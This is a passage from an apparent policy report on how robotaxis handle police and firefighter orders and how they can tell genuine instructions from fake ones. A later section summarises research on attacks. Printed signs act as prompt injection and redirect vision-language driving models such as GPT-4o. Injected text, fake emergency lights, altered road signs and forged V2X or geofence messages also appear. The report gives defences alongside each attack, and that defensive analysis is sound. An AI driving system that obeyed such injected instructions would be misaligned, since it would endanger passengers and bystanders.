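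Backing away is worth testing for cases like Fulop's, at least when the road behind is empty. The car would be harder to hold in place, and it wouldn't have to drive at anyone. But a car reversing at walking pace can't outrun a man on foot, and five men on e-bikes could surround it again. Attackers could also herd a car into a side street by walking towards it, so it would have to stop after a short distance, which limits the benefit.

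A licensed occupant can take over more easily when the car is stopped than when it is moving, because she can look around before she sets off. But she needs a steering wheel and pedals, which some robotaxis lack, and many people take a taxi home because they have been drinking and so should not drive. A remote employee could check her licence and speak to her first, but the check might take too long during an attack or a disaster. If the car skipped the check, a thief could drive it away, or an attacker could force the passenger to drive.

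Getting out is the only remedy that requires no part of the car to work except its doors. Someone outside could pose as company staff and persuade a passenger to unlock the doors. A child who gets out might run into traffic, and a passenger who can't walk may have to stay in the car. Kröger and Brettin mention smarter door locks as a possible improvement. A lock could open only on the side away from traffic, for example, but this would not have helped the people in the middle lane in Wuhan, who needed the police to stop the traffic or the taxi to move.

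## What happens when police or firefighters give the vehicle an order?

Police officers and firefighters can order an automated vehicle to stop, move or keep away. The newest rules require the vehicle or the company behind it to respond, and the company largely decides how. A passenger has no formal way to object, although she can tell the company's staff that the order puts her at risk. A fallback user can take the controls, but she then has the same duty to obey as any other driver.

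### The orders and how they reach the vehicle

Most orders reach the vehicle the same way they would reach a human driver. The United Kingdom submitted draft UN guidance on road safety agents in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the draft mentions lights, sirens, audio messages, written signs and messages on a light bar. Its examples of orders are to pull over, give way, stop after a collision, move out of the way, avoid a specific road and not overtake. Police and firefighters may also want a vehicle to leave a whole area or stay exactly where it is.

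| Order | Example | What the response depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over | A patrol car follows with its lights on | Whether the signal is meant for this vehicle, and where it can stop |
| Give way | An ambulance comes up from behind | Which side the ambulance will pass on |
| Move out of the way | A fire engine needs the space where the vehicle is standing | Where there is room, and who is close to the vehicle |
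| Avoid a road | An officer stands at a closed junction | Which streets are closed, and for how long |
| Leave an area | The fire service clears several blocks | Where the boundary is, and which way out is safe |
| Stay put | Hoses or injured people lie around the vehicle | Who may release it, and when |

An automated driving system (ADS) usually stops when it can't determine what to do. Stopping satisfies an order to pull over or stay put, but a car that stops in its lane in front of an ambulance makes things worse.

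Another proposal in the archive would add a statement that the orders, and the ways officers give them, depend on the country of operation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer that sells a car in ten countries may therefore have to prepare it for ten sets of signals.

Officers need to know whether anyone is driving. Without a visible sign, they might spend the first seconds of an emergency giving orders to an empty seat. Japan has proposed a marker lamp at the front and rear of automated vehicles, partly to make enforcement easier. About 70% of survey respondents in Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany supported making automated and manual driving distinguishable from outside, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

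### What Regulation 185 requires

UN Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, requires an automated driving system (ADS) to have strategies for detecting and responding to orders from road safety agents. The ADS can carry out the order itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance also allows the ADS to hand control to a fallback user, if the car has one, and allows manufacturers to rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive. The guidance adds no obligations of its own.

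Suppose a firefighter waves a driverless taxi back from a hose lying across the street. The ADS could recognise the gesture and reverse. Or it could detect only that someone in uniform is signalling, stop, and ask remote staff to choose a path. The firefighter could also get in and back the taxi up herself. Any of these could satisfy the requirement, but they would take very different amounts of time, and the last would take a firefighter away from the fire.

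The drafters have disagreed about how much of this the manufacturer may leave to people. Their explanatory text made the ADS always responsible for detecting orders. A change request summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* would also make it always responsible for responding to them, and would delete two examples of remote intervention because that subject belongs to the next phase of the work. GlobalAutoRegs reports a parallel request covering ambulances and other priority vehicles.

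The wording matters in practice. If a call to remote staff is a sufficient response, a company can meet the requirement on an ordinary day and fail it in a disaster, when every vehicle calls at once, as happened during the San Francisco blackout. If the ADS must respond without help, it needs software that can follow a police officer's improvised hand signals, which is much harder to build. It would be reasonable to expect the ADS to pull over and make way for ambulances by itself, and to allow remote help with unusual orders. A British paper for the next phase also raises the question of what an ADS should do when expected remote support does not arrive.

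If the ADS responds to an order by handing over to a fallback user, the user needs time to take control. At 50 km/h a car covers 139 metres in ten seconds, which could take it past the officer and into whatever he was trying to protect. A July 2026 proposal, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would accept the handover as a proper response if the ADS manages its response appropriately in the meantime. The car would presumably have to slow down or stop for the officer if the user had not yet taken over. The proposal would also accept switching the ADS off so that somebody else can carry out the order.

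### California's emergency geofence

California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has applied since 1 July 2026 to manufacturers whose vehicles run without a human operator on board. They must maintain a telephone line for emergency officials and fit each vehicle with a two-way voice device that lets officials nearby speak to a remote human operator. The law also lets police send the manufacturer a notice when its vehicle breaks a traffic rule, since there is no driver to ticket.

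San Francisco's dispatchers had trouble reaching Waymo on its emergency line during the blackout. In April 2026, California's motor vehicle department adopted rules that require companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds.

The most powerful tool in the law is the emergency geofence. An official sends the manufacturer a message identifying an area, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. One message can redirect hundreds of vehicles, including many that no officer has seen. The manufacturer has to confirm very quickly that the message is genuine.

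The deadline most naturally applies to when the company instructs its vehicles, not when the last one leaves. A car at 40 km/h covers 1.3 km in two minutes, so it could enter a small emergency scene after the official has sent the message. A car stuck in traffic inside the area might need far longer to get out. Officers on the street will still need hand signals and the voice link for vehicles already in front of them.

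Leaving the area is also riskier than avoiding it. A car outside the boundary only has to choose another route, while one inside may have to drive past the fire, or through people fleeing it, to get out. If a firefighter beside that car orders it to stay put, that contradicts the official order to leave. The firefighter's order should normally come first, because the firefighter can see what is under the wheels and the official who drew the boundary probably can't.

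### Texas and Great Britain

Texas tightened its rules in 2026 after robotaxis had blocked first responders. Companies need a licence and an emergency response plan, and their fleets face stronger oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Under the state law behind these rules, Senate Bill 2807 of 2025, the plan must explain how first responders can reach the fleet's support staff and safely get a vehicle off the road. This helps crews that have read the plan, but the plan alone does not oblige a company to move a car within a set time. In California, a geofence does set a time limit for instructing the fleet.

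The policing part of Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers stopping and seizing automated vehicles. The Act distinguishes journeys with a "user-in-charge", who is in a position to take the controls, from journeys without one, for which a licensed operator is responsible. A user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but is responsible for their own driving after taking over. The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how British police will use it.

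### Driverless cars at emergency scenes

Rules about obeying orders depend on the vehicle noticing an emergency. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, head of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), wrote to developers that vehicles often did not. NHTSA said it had identified "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders over several months. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had blocked ambulances and firefighters. Morrison also mentioned failures to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026).

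Morrison called the inability to handle such scenes a "functional insufficiency". In safety engineering, this means a system is not capable enough for its task even though nothing in it has broken. In the letter published by NHTSA, he also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and pointed out that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail.

He had good reason to reject it. A single car may seldom meet a fire engine at work, but a large urban fleet will meet one regularly, so a company should expect these encounters rather than treat each one as a freak event.

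The letter called for action but did not create a new rule. NHTSA promised to meet with the companies by the end of July. It then opened a consultation on its voluntary guidance for automated driving, which may include a chapter on interactions with emergency responders. Comments are due to close on 31 July 2027, so complete federal guidance is unlikely to come soon.

In March 2026, a Waymo got in the way of an ambulance responding to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas, and a police officer climbed in and moved the car. He could do this because the car was accessible and had a steering wheel. In a vehicle without driving controls, he would have had to wait for remote staff or find some way to push it.

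### Moving the vehicle by hand

For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Next Generation Steering Device*, Xie and Lin (2025) asked firefighters what they would want in that situation. The firefighters wanted immediate control at the vehicle itself, with full authority and without relying on the robotaxi company. They considered pushing and winching too limited and wanted one person to be able to move the car precisely in a tight space.

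Firefighters working on the ground preferred a stuck robotaxi to move away by default, while commanding officers preferred it to stay. The crew needs the space, and the commander needs to know that nothing will start moving unexpectedly. Xie and Lin concluded that first responders need both a way to freeze the vehicle and a way to send it off by itself.

Their own design, HALOGRIP, is a visible steering device built into the dashboard of an imagined robotaxi of 2035. A firefighter scans an identity card on the pillar beside the door to unlock the vehicle, then scans it again inside to release the device. Turning the device steers the car, tilting it forward accelerates, and tilting it back slows the car or reverses it. The speed limit is 15 km/h, the buttons are large enough for gloved hands, and a display on the windscreen shows which mode the car is in.

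At 15 km/h a car can clear a 25-metre stretch in about six seconds, so the low speed limit causes little delay. The two identity checks could be a bigger problem. A crew from a neighbouring county might have cards that the reader doesn't recognise, and a burnt or flooded car might have no working reader. The thesis leaves testing in real conditions to future work, and its interviews can't show how quickly a firefighter under stress would learn to accelerate by tilting a wheel. The students designed the steering device for Autoliv, a supplier of car safety equipment, which had set them that task.

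The firefighters also worried that each manufacturer would put the controls somewhere different, as already happens with the high-voltage parts of electric cars. In the Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders*, Tom Dwiggins, the fire chief of Chandler, Arizona, makes the same complaint about robotaxis now on the road, saying that crews have to guess how to immobilise a vehicle, open its doors and contact its staff. A firefighter on a four-minute drive to an emergency will not stop to look up which company's car is in the way. A common procedure would help with every order an officer gives at the roadside and would require no new technology.

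If police officers routinely move stuck cars manually, the company has less reason to make the cars move by themselves. Bryant Walker Smith told the newspaper that a company loses much of its incentive to act when somebody else takes on the responsibility. Emergency crews already do a lot of unpaid work for robotaxi fleets. In Waymo's first nine months in Austin, the city recorded 99 calls about passengers who had fallen asleep and would not respond to remote staff. Only about 3% of such calls end with a trip to hospital.

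### A geofence on the way to hospital

In December 2025, a woman gave birth in the back of a Waymo on her way to a San Francisco hospital. After the vehicle detected "unusual activity", a remote assistant called to check on her and then contacted 911. Suppose that during a similar ride under the 2026 rules, the fire service issues a geofence for an area between the car and the hospital.

When police or firefighters close an area to automated vehicles, California law requires the manufacturer to direct the car to avoid the area, or to leave if it is already inside. The passenger has no part in this. If the area is a circle with a 1 km radius and the passenger's route would have run through the middle, following the edge adds about 1.1 km, or a little under three minutes at 25 km/h. With a 3 km radius, the detour adds about eight minutes. Real streets would usually make both detours longer.

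Most passengers can tolerate a short detour, but no detour leads to a hospital inside the boundary. If a passenger is going to that hospital, the company has to decide whether to take her to another one, stop at the edge so that an ambulance can collect her, or ask the official for an exception. It should tell her about the restriction at once, because if she finds out only when the car turns the wrong way, she has lost time in which she could have called 911.

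The passenger cannot contest the geofence herself. She can enter another destination, end the ride or ask remote staff to make her case. A human taxi driver could stop at the cordon, point to the patient in the back seat and ask an officer to let them through. A geofence prevents that conversation. The loss is greater because the geofence applies to automated fleets but not to ordinary cars, so a human driver could take the same patient along the road if the police have not closed it.

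An exception for medical emergencies would be humane, but it would need more than the passenger's word, because people would otherwise claim an emergency to get home through a closed district. Remote staff could connect the passenger to a 911 dispatcher, who could decide whether the car should enter, meet an ambulance or turn back. The dispatcher is also more likely than the company to know what is burning. The call would take a minute or two, and the duty to avoid the area does not require the company to offer it.

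### An officer waves the car on

Suppose a driverless taxi approaches a crash at 30 km/h, and an officer waves it past just as the passenger asks it to stop because she is about to be sick. In most cases the car can do both, passing the officer first and pulling over 100 metres further on, 12 seconds later. It should tell her that it is going to stop, because otherwise she may think it has ignored her.

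Regulation 185 would require a strategy for responding to the officer. EU rules entitle the passenger to request a stop, but the car chooses where, and a spot beside a crash is rarely the safest. The rules therefore favour the officer for the next few metres, though they don't explicitly say whose instruction takes priority. The operator decides how far the car goes before it stops and whether staff speak to the passenger first.

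If there is a fire in the cabin or the passenger is being attacked, stopping beside the officer, with the hazard lights on and the doors unlocked, could be better than obeying his signal to drive on. He waved the car on because he didn't know about the emergency. A human driver would wind down the window and shout to him. Twelve more seconds could be dangerous, and the officer may be the nearest person who can help.

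California's voice device is a partial substitute, since it lets the remote operator speak to the officer. But the passenger may be talking to a different employee through the cabin screen. Waymo's specialised staff coordinate with first responders, while riders with a medical emergency can contact its remote support staff or call 911. Unless the company connects the two conversations, one employee may tell the officer that the car will move on while another tells the passenger that it will stop.

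A passenger's actions can also mean that the car should not obey an officer who waves it on. Pulling a Cybercab's door lever all the way up releases the door and requests a stop in the lane. It is unsafe to drive on while the door is open and someone is climbing out, even if an officer signals the car to go. The passenger has no right to overrule the officer, but the car still has to avoid injuring the passenger.

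### A fallback user rejects a police stop

The last conflict involves a car with a driving seat. A fallback user is watching a film on the motorway when a patrol car comes up behind with its lights on. The ADS recognises the signal and begins to pull over, but she wants to keep going.

The person in the driver's seat can usually prevent the stop. Under UN Regulation 157, firm steering normally switches off the automated driving system. Once she is driving, the order applies to her as it would to any driver, and if she accelerates away, she is the one fleeing from the police.

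If the car asks the user to take over and she ignores the request because she doesn't want to stop, the car eventually stops by itself. The amendments to Regulation 185 that Canada and others proposed in September 2026 would keep it that way, because they let the ADS resume driving after a failed handover only if the user started the handover. A police order that triggers a takeover request would therefore end with either the user driving and able to answer for herself or the car stopped.

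The manufacturer still has to choose whether the ADS pulls over first and offers control once the car is stationary, or hands over control at motorway speed and leaves the stop to the user. Pulling over first seems safer when the ADS can recognise the signal and find a shoulder. The user then doesn't have to take over in a hurry, and the officer doesn't end up in a chase that starts only because a startled user grabbed the wheel.

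In a car that doesn't need a fallback user, the same amendments would keep a drunk owner from taking the controls to escape the police, if the system recognised that she was unfit to drive. A sober owner might be able to take the controls, and would then have the duty to stop.

A user may not want the vehicle to pull over because she fears that the people behind her are not police. In an ordinary car, she could slow down, put on her hazard lights and drive to a well-lit place while she phoned to check. The draft guidance gives three ways of responding to an officer but does not mention such a delay. If the automated driving system (ADS) has no setting for it, she has to take over the driving and make the call at the same time.

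## How can a genuine instruction be told from a fake one?

An automated vehicle can check who sent a signed digital message, but it can't verify flashing lights, an officer's raised hand or a row of cones in the same way. For those it must rely on clues such as uniforms and markings, which an impostor can copy. Even a verified sender can be wrong about road conditions. Because a vehicle will sometimes misjudge an instruction, it needs responses that do little harm when its judgment is wrong.

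An automated vehicle can wrongly obey a fake instruction or ignore a genuine one. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both mistakes with three signs that all read "TURN RIGHT". One directs a car around a roadblock, another is a parking sign that has nothing to do with the trip, and the third was put up by an attacker to send the car off a cliff. Because the wording is identical, the car can't determine which sign to follow from the text alone.

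### Lights and sirens

Human drivers recognise a police car by its lights, siren and markings. Many countries reserve certain light colours for emergency vehicles, but this only restricts who may lawfully use the lights. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) bought emergency lights from Amazon and AliExpress for the experiments in *PaniCar*.

Requiring a siren as well as flashing lights would not help much. A loudspeaker can play a siren, and *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) notes that emergency vehicles sometimes run with their lights on and the siren off, particularly at night. A car that waited for both would ignore some genuine officers. Markings are a better clue, but unmarked police cars have none.

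Flashing lights can also make the vehicle that carries them harder to detect. Feldman and colleagues put red and blue lights on a white Honda Civic and filmed it with the front camera of a Tesla Model 3. With the lights off, three widely used detection programs identified the Civic as a car with more than 90% confidence. With the lights on, their confidence rose and fell with the flashes, at times dropping below 40% and in one frame to 3%. Detection software reports an object only if its confidence passes a set threshold, so it could miss a parked police car in some frames.

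The researchers found similar swings in footage from six other driver-assistance cameras. Software that follows objects from one frame to the next did not fill the gaps. The effect was strongest in the dark and varied with the lights. A set of blue lights hardly affected one program's confidence scores, but with a red and blue set, about a fifth of the scores were below 40%.

Feldman and colleagues ran freely available detection software on recorded video because they had no access to the cars' own software, so their results can't establish why Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles in the 16 crashes that prompted the study. A driverless taxi that also uses lidar may be less affected. But the experiments raise the possibility that someone could use cheap lights to hide a stationary vehicle from approaching cars.

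As a defence, the researchers built a filter that removes the glare and combined it with a detector trained on pictures of emergency lights. For two of the programs they tested, average confidence rose by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the lowest confidence rose by 0.33. The system also kept analysing the original picture. An automated driving system (ADS) would need to do the same, because without the flashes it would detect the police car but miss the order to pull over.

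### Hand signals

Police hand signals can override traffic lights and road signs. *RSC-GestureNet* (2026), which presents software for recognising Chinese police gestures, notes that a missed stop gesture or an unstable reading of a turn gesture directly affects what the car plans to do next.

*When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes a system that correctly recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to decide. A car at 50 km/h travels less than nine metres in that time, so decision time is not the main difficulty. The test used a standard set of gestures under controlled conditions, while an officer at a crash may be waving a torch in the rain. The paper also cites an independent review that found some commercial robotaxis can now respond to police gestures.

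An automated vehicle may understand a gesture without knowing whether the person is entitled to make it. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene data, found only one public collection of police-gesture videos. Its 21 clips, some filmed indoors, show people imitating eight Chinese police gestures. Software can therefore do well on these clips without being able to tell a police officer from someone imitating one.

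A uniform and a patrol car parked nearby are evidence of authority, but a person without them may still be giving a genuine instruction, such as a bystander directing traffic around a crash before the police arrive. According to *When Stopping Fails*, such uncertainty affects automated vehicles' decisions inconsistently. It would make sense to treat "stop" and "go" differently. A car can usually stop for a stranger with little risk, but it should go only if its own sensors confirm that the way is clear. A prankster could still stop the car, but he can already do that by standing in front of it.

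### Cones and altered road signs

A car can't tell from a traffic cone alone who put it there. It could compare cones with a list of planned roadworks, but firefighters at a crash will not have registered theirs. If the car ignored every unregistered cone, it could drive into closed freeway lanes, as some Waymos did in 2026. Driving around a prankster's cones usually does less harm than ignoring real ones. The car can also look for workers, parked equipment and cones that gradually narrow the lane, although a determined attacker could imitate some of this.

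Road signs have more protection because a car can check them against its map, but most research has tested the camera alone. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed that altered signs could consistently fool the sign recognition in a commercial car. Later work found that such attacks don't carry over easily from one car to another.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four production cars on the roof of a car park, altering stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs to try to stop the cars recognising them. They used three published attacks, each in two versions, on five pairings of a car and a sign, for 30 combinations in all. In 28 of them, the car recognised the altered sign on all three runs. In the other two, which both involved a stop sign and the same car, it missed the sign every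 time. The original papers on these attacks had reported an average success rate of about 52% when attackers did not know the target software.

The tests took place at 5 mph on sunny afternoons, and the cars only had to display the sign to a driver. Still, most of the attacks failed completely, so a high success rate against laboratory software is weak evidence of danger on the road. Two attacks worked every time, which is a reason to test each car model separately.

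Wang and colleagues also discovered that three of the four cars remember signs. They showed a car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The car still reacted as if the sign were there. This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has ten chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack works on each with a probability of 50%, independently of the others:

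chance of hiding a real sign = 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

chance that the car accepts a fake sign at least once = 1 − 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

Real camera images a fraction of a second apart are not independent, so the true gap is probably smaller. The road tests covered only hidden signs, so they don't show how readily these cars would accept a fake one. A car could reduce the risk by discarding a sign from memory when later images or the map contradict it.

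### Written signs and vision-language models

Officers may legitimately give orders in writing. The draft UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs includes written signs and light-bar messages, so an ADS can't ignore text. Some developers want to handle such unusual scenes with vision-language models, which process pictures and text together. These models can read a handwritten "road closed" notice, but they may also follow a sign that an attacker is holding up.

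Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested this with two models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL. In one test, the model received street scenes from six camera positions, answered questions about them and chose an action. In another, it controlled a small robot car while a second car blocked its way, so the correct decision was to stop. The researchers designed signs to make the model choose a different action. The table's street-scene results are for images they had not used to design the signs.

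| Test | Model | Chose the attacker's action without a sign | With a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | GPT-4o | 2% | 82% |
| Street scenes | InternVL | 33% | 51% |
| Robot car, sign on the car ahead | GPT-4o | 4% | 88% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | GPT-4o | 4% | 93% |
| Robot car, sign on the car ahead | InternVL | 17% | 54% |
| Robot car, sign beside the route | InternVL | 17% | 42% |

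In one robot test, GPT-4o's explanation included the risk of a collision from moving forward, but still concluded that it was safe based on the sign. Some simpler signs failed, and the model correctly stopped for pedestrians. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mix of Spanish and English also worked on the street scenes, so bystanders might not understand the instructions to the car.

In another experiment, closer to the problem of fake police, a drone system searched for a Santa Cruz police car in a scene with an unmarked cruiser and a black civilian sports car. When the researchers added the words "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" to the sports car, the model identified it as the police car. An ADS that recognised police cars mainly by their lettering would be easy to deceive with a sticker.

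None of these tests involved a production car, and GPT-4o is now an old model, but the weakness is common. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading text reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%. Newer models can also wrongly ignore helpful instructions. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, GPT-5 could read the added text but followed helpful instructions less than 4% of the time, and it seldom followed misleading ones either.

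Chang and colleagues tested a filter that removed every written instruction, but it blocked all the helpful ones as well as the misleading ones. In their alternative, the model first writes down any text in the picture, then judges whether the text is a legitimate warning or an attempt to redirect the model, and only then plans what to do. With GPT-4o, fewer than 6% of misleading instructions succeeded, and the model followed more than 80% of the helpful ones.

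The judging step is essential. When Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote down the text before planning but didn't judge it, it followed 36% of misleading instructions, up from 5.5%. Giving signs more weight had made it easier to mislead. Chang and colleagues measured this on tasks such as editing pictures, and only illustrated the driving case with altered street scenes. Three steps also take longer than one, and that delay matters in a car travelling at 50 km/h.

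A simpler safeguard for driving would be to limit what text can change. A sign might change the car's route, but it should never cancel braking for a pedestrian or an obstacle. A separate collision-avoidance system that doesn't read signs could have stopped the robot car regardless of the language model's output.

### How a signed radio message works

Vehicles and roadside equipment can also exchange radio messages, known as V2X (vehicle-to-everything) communication. Suppose equipment beside a crash broadcasts "right lane closed for 400 metres until 14:20". A digital signature lets approaching cars check where the message came from. The main system for this in North America is the Security Credential Management System, which uses the IEEE 1609.2 standard.

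Devices receive their certificates long before the crash. *Pseudonym Scheme Based on Hybrid Certificates for Security Credential Management System* (2026) describes a system in which trust starts with a root certificate authority, whose certificate appears on a published list. An enrolment authority gives each approved device an enrolment certificate, which a vehicle uses to request short-lived certificates for signing everyday messages. A certificate contains a public key, which anyone may know, along with its period of validity and what its holder may send. The device keeps the matching private key secret.

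To announce the lane closure, the roadside equipment uses its private key to calculate a signature from the exact contents of the message. It then broadcasts the message, the signature and its certificate. A car that receives them makes several checks before it acts.

| Check | What it catches |
|---|---|
| The certificate leads back to a trusted root authority | A sender that nobody has approved |
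| The certificate allows this type of message | An ordinary car posing as a road authority |
| The signature matches the message and the public key | A change from 400 to 4,000 metres |
| The certificate is still valid and the message is recent | A recording of yesterday's closure |
| The certificate has not been revoked | A device whose key the authorities know to be stolen |

The check that a message is recent stops a replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. The message should also state where it applies. Otherwise, an attacker could record the closure message at 14:05 and broadcast it on another road a few minutes later, before it expires.

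Ordinary vehicles use several short-lived certificates under different pseudonyms, so nobody can follow a car from place to place by its signature. Short lifetimes also limit how long a thief can use a stolen key. Messages between vehicles must fit into packets of 1,400 bytes, which leaves little room for elaborate proof.

Revocation is the slowest part. If a thief copies a key at 09:00, the owner reports it at 11:00 and a car receives the updated list of revoked certificates at 18:00, the car will accept forged messages for nine hours. *CATS* (2025) describes a faster approach in which devices need a short code to keep activating their certificates. The authorities can then stop a stolen device from activating more certificates by withholding the code, without waiting for every car to receive a list. Presumably, a legitimate device that loses its connection for too long may also become unable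 to sign messages.

### What a signature cannot prove

A valid signature shows that an authorised key signed a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the message is true (that a lane is closed, for example) or that the key's rightful holder still controls it. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) explains that a compromised vehicle with valid credentials can broadcast a false position, speed or hazard that passes every cryptographic check. A broken sensor can also put false data in a validly signed message, without any attacker.

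*A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management* (2026) lists attackers who copy another vehicle's keys or certificates, and authorised users who add false data. *CATS* also mentions a single attacker posing as many vehicles. One dishonest car could make a false report of a traffic jam seem convincing by sending it ten times under different identities. Pseudonyms can make this harder to notice, since a vehicle is supposed to have several.

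A car can check a radio message against its own sensors. If the message warns of a stationary lorry 50 metres ahead and the sensors detect 200 metres of empty road, the message is probably false. But radio is most useful for hazards that the car can't detect. *Mode 0* (Jiang and Gu, 2026) gives the example of roadside equipment with raised sensors that detects a pedestrian stepping out from behind an obstruction. The approaching car can't confirm the warning yet, but it should slow down anyway, because a false warning would delay it by only a few seconds.

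Jiang and Gu want traffic authorities to own this equipment and use it mostly to give advice, but to be able to issue mandatory orders during large hazards. Such orders could clear a road quickly, but they would make the key that signs them much more valuable to steal. Jiang and Gu's simulations tested how well the radio system shares its capacity, not whether vehicles could resist a false order. A car should refuse to drive into an obstacle even if the order to move has a valid signature.

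### Geofences and commands from remote staff

A forged emergency geofence could make hundreds of vehicles leave or avoid an area at once. People trying to get away might find no taxis, or the vehicles might all be sent into the same few streets. A forged cancellation of a real geofence could be worse, because it might send cars back towards a fire.

California's two-minute deadline leaves little time for phone calls, so most checks have to be automatic. A company could register each agency in advance, require a signed message, and reject any area outside the agency's territory. Each message should have a number and an expiry time so that nobody can reuse an old one. The company could also require a second official to approve very large areas. Changing a single digit in a message could increase a geofence's radius from 1 km to 5 km, making its area 25 times as large, or about 79 square kilometres.

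If the area is small, the company could immediately tell its cars to avoid it and call the agency on a known number afterwards, because a detour is easy to reverse. Telling cars already inside to leave is riskier and deserves more checking. A cancellation should need at least as much proof as the original order.

The car can check that a command from remote staff came through the company's system, but an intruder with an employee's login would pass this check. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) covers the related danger of text reaching a driving model through a compromised cloud service, a manipulated voice command or a third-party app. In its tests, adding one irrelevant instruction to the model's text input could make the model stop responding to the road scene altogether. The tests were run on language models and did not involve breaking into a robotaxi company's systems.

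Developers can keep such text away from driving decisions by giving remote staff a fixed set of commands, such as approving a proposed path, instead of free text. The car should check each command against its own sensors. Speed limits reduce the harm from a bad command. EU rules, for example, set a limit of 6 km/h for moving a stopped car to a better spot. A company could also require two employees to approve anything that affects the whole fleet.

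Passengers also need a way to check whether an instruction is genuine. If a voice or message in the cabin tells a passenger to get out on a dark street, she should be able to call support through the app or the car's own button to confirm it. She shouldn't rely on a phone number that came with the instruction.

### When the police might be impostors

Police forces commonly advise drivers who doubt that a stop is genuine to slow down, put on their hazard lights, drive to a nearby well-lit public place and call the emergency number. The dispatcher can check whether an officer is making the stop. The low speed and hazard lights show a genuine officer that the driver has noticed him and isn't trying to escape.

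A passenger in a driverless taxi can call the dispatcher, but she can't follow the rest of the usual advice, which is to slow down, switch on the hazard lights, and continue a short distance to a suitable place. A button could tell the car to do this while the company or the passenger contacted the dispatcher. This would be less drastic than the passenger override that Koopman raised.

Companies already talk to the police during traffic stops, but often only once the car is stationary. When officers in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo after an illegal U-turn, they contacted the company to report the mistake, according to Carrier Management (2025). Motor1's *Man Gets In Waymo. Then The Self-Driving Car Gets Pulled Over* describes a passenger who sat in a stopped Waymo while support staff discussed the reason with an officer. If the officer were an impostor, this conversation would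 come too late to choose a safer place to stop. Staff would also learn little from a voice claiming to be the police, so they would have to call the dispatcher themselves to check.

Briefly delaying a stop need not be new behaviour for an automated car. After San Francisco police stopped a Cruise car in 2022, the company said the car had yielded to the police vehicle and then "pulled over to the nearest safe location" (Fortune, 2022). Cruise had also given the police a dedicated number to call. A passenger's request could change what counts as safe, so that the car would drive on to a lit petrol station 500 metres ahead instead of stopping in an empty lay-by.

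A patrol car could send the taxi a signed message containing its number plate and an instruction to stop. In many cases, this could confirm that the instruction was genuine before anyone made a call. But officers must be able to stop a car when their equipment is broken or out of date, so a missing message would not prove that they were impostors. A missing entry in the dispatcher's records would not prove it either.

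### What it means when the dispatcher finds no record

Suppose that one stop in 1,000 is fake. The dispatcher finds no record for 99% of the fake stops, but also for 2% of the genuine ones, perhaps because the officer hasn't reported the stop yet. These figures are invented, but they show how to interpret the dispatcher's answer. In 100,000 stops, the results would be:

| | Record found | No record | Total |
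|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 97,902 | 1,998 | 99,900 |
| Fake | 1 | 99 | 100 |
| Total | 97,903 | 2,097 | 100,000 |

If the dispatcher finds no record, the chance that the stop is fake is 99 ÷ 2,097, or about 4.7%. That is 47 times the original risk, but the officer is still genuine in more than 95% of these cases, because genuine stops are so much more common that even the small share without a record outnumbers the fakes. If the dispatcher does find a record, the chance that the stop is fake is only about 1 in 98,000.

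When a dispatcher has no record of a stop, the chance that it is fake depends on how common fake stops are and how often records of genuine stops are missing. An unmarked car on an empty road at night might justify more suspicion. If one such stop in 50 were fake, the missing record would raise the chance to about 50%. But a genuine stop may also be missing from the dispatcher's records because the dispatcher works for the city and the officer for the highway patrol. If records were missing for 10% of genuine stops, and one stop in 1,000 were fake, a missing record would raise the chance to only about 1%.

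As a second check, the dispatcher could ask all nearby patrols by radio whether one of them is making the stop. If this check had the same error rates as the first and were independent of it, a second negative answer would raise the chance that the stop is fake from 4.7% to about 71%. In practice, the checks would not be fully independent, because an officer who is too busy to report a stop may also miss the radio call.

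### Why a short delay is better than refusing

If a taxi refused to stop whenever the dispatcher found no record, it would refuse about 20 genuine officers for every impostor. When the officer is genuine, a short delay does far less harm than a refusal. At 30 km/h, a taxi covers one kilometre in two minutes, which in a city is often enough to reach a busier street. The delay also gives the dispatcher time to ask other patrols or send a marked car.

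We can compare obeying at once with delaying by letting *H* be the harm that reaching a lit place would prevent if the stop is fake, and *D* the harm of delaying a genuine officer. After "no record", delaying is better if:

0.047 × *H* > 0.953 × *D*

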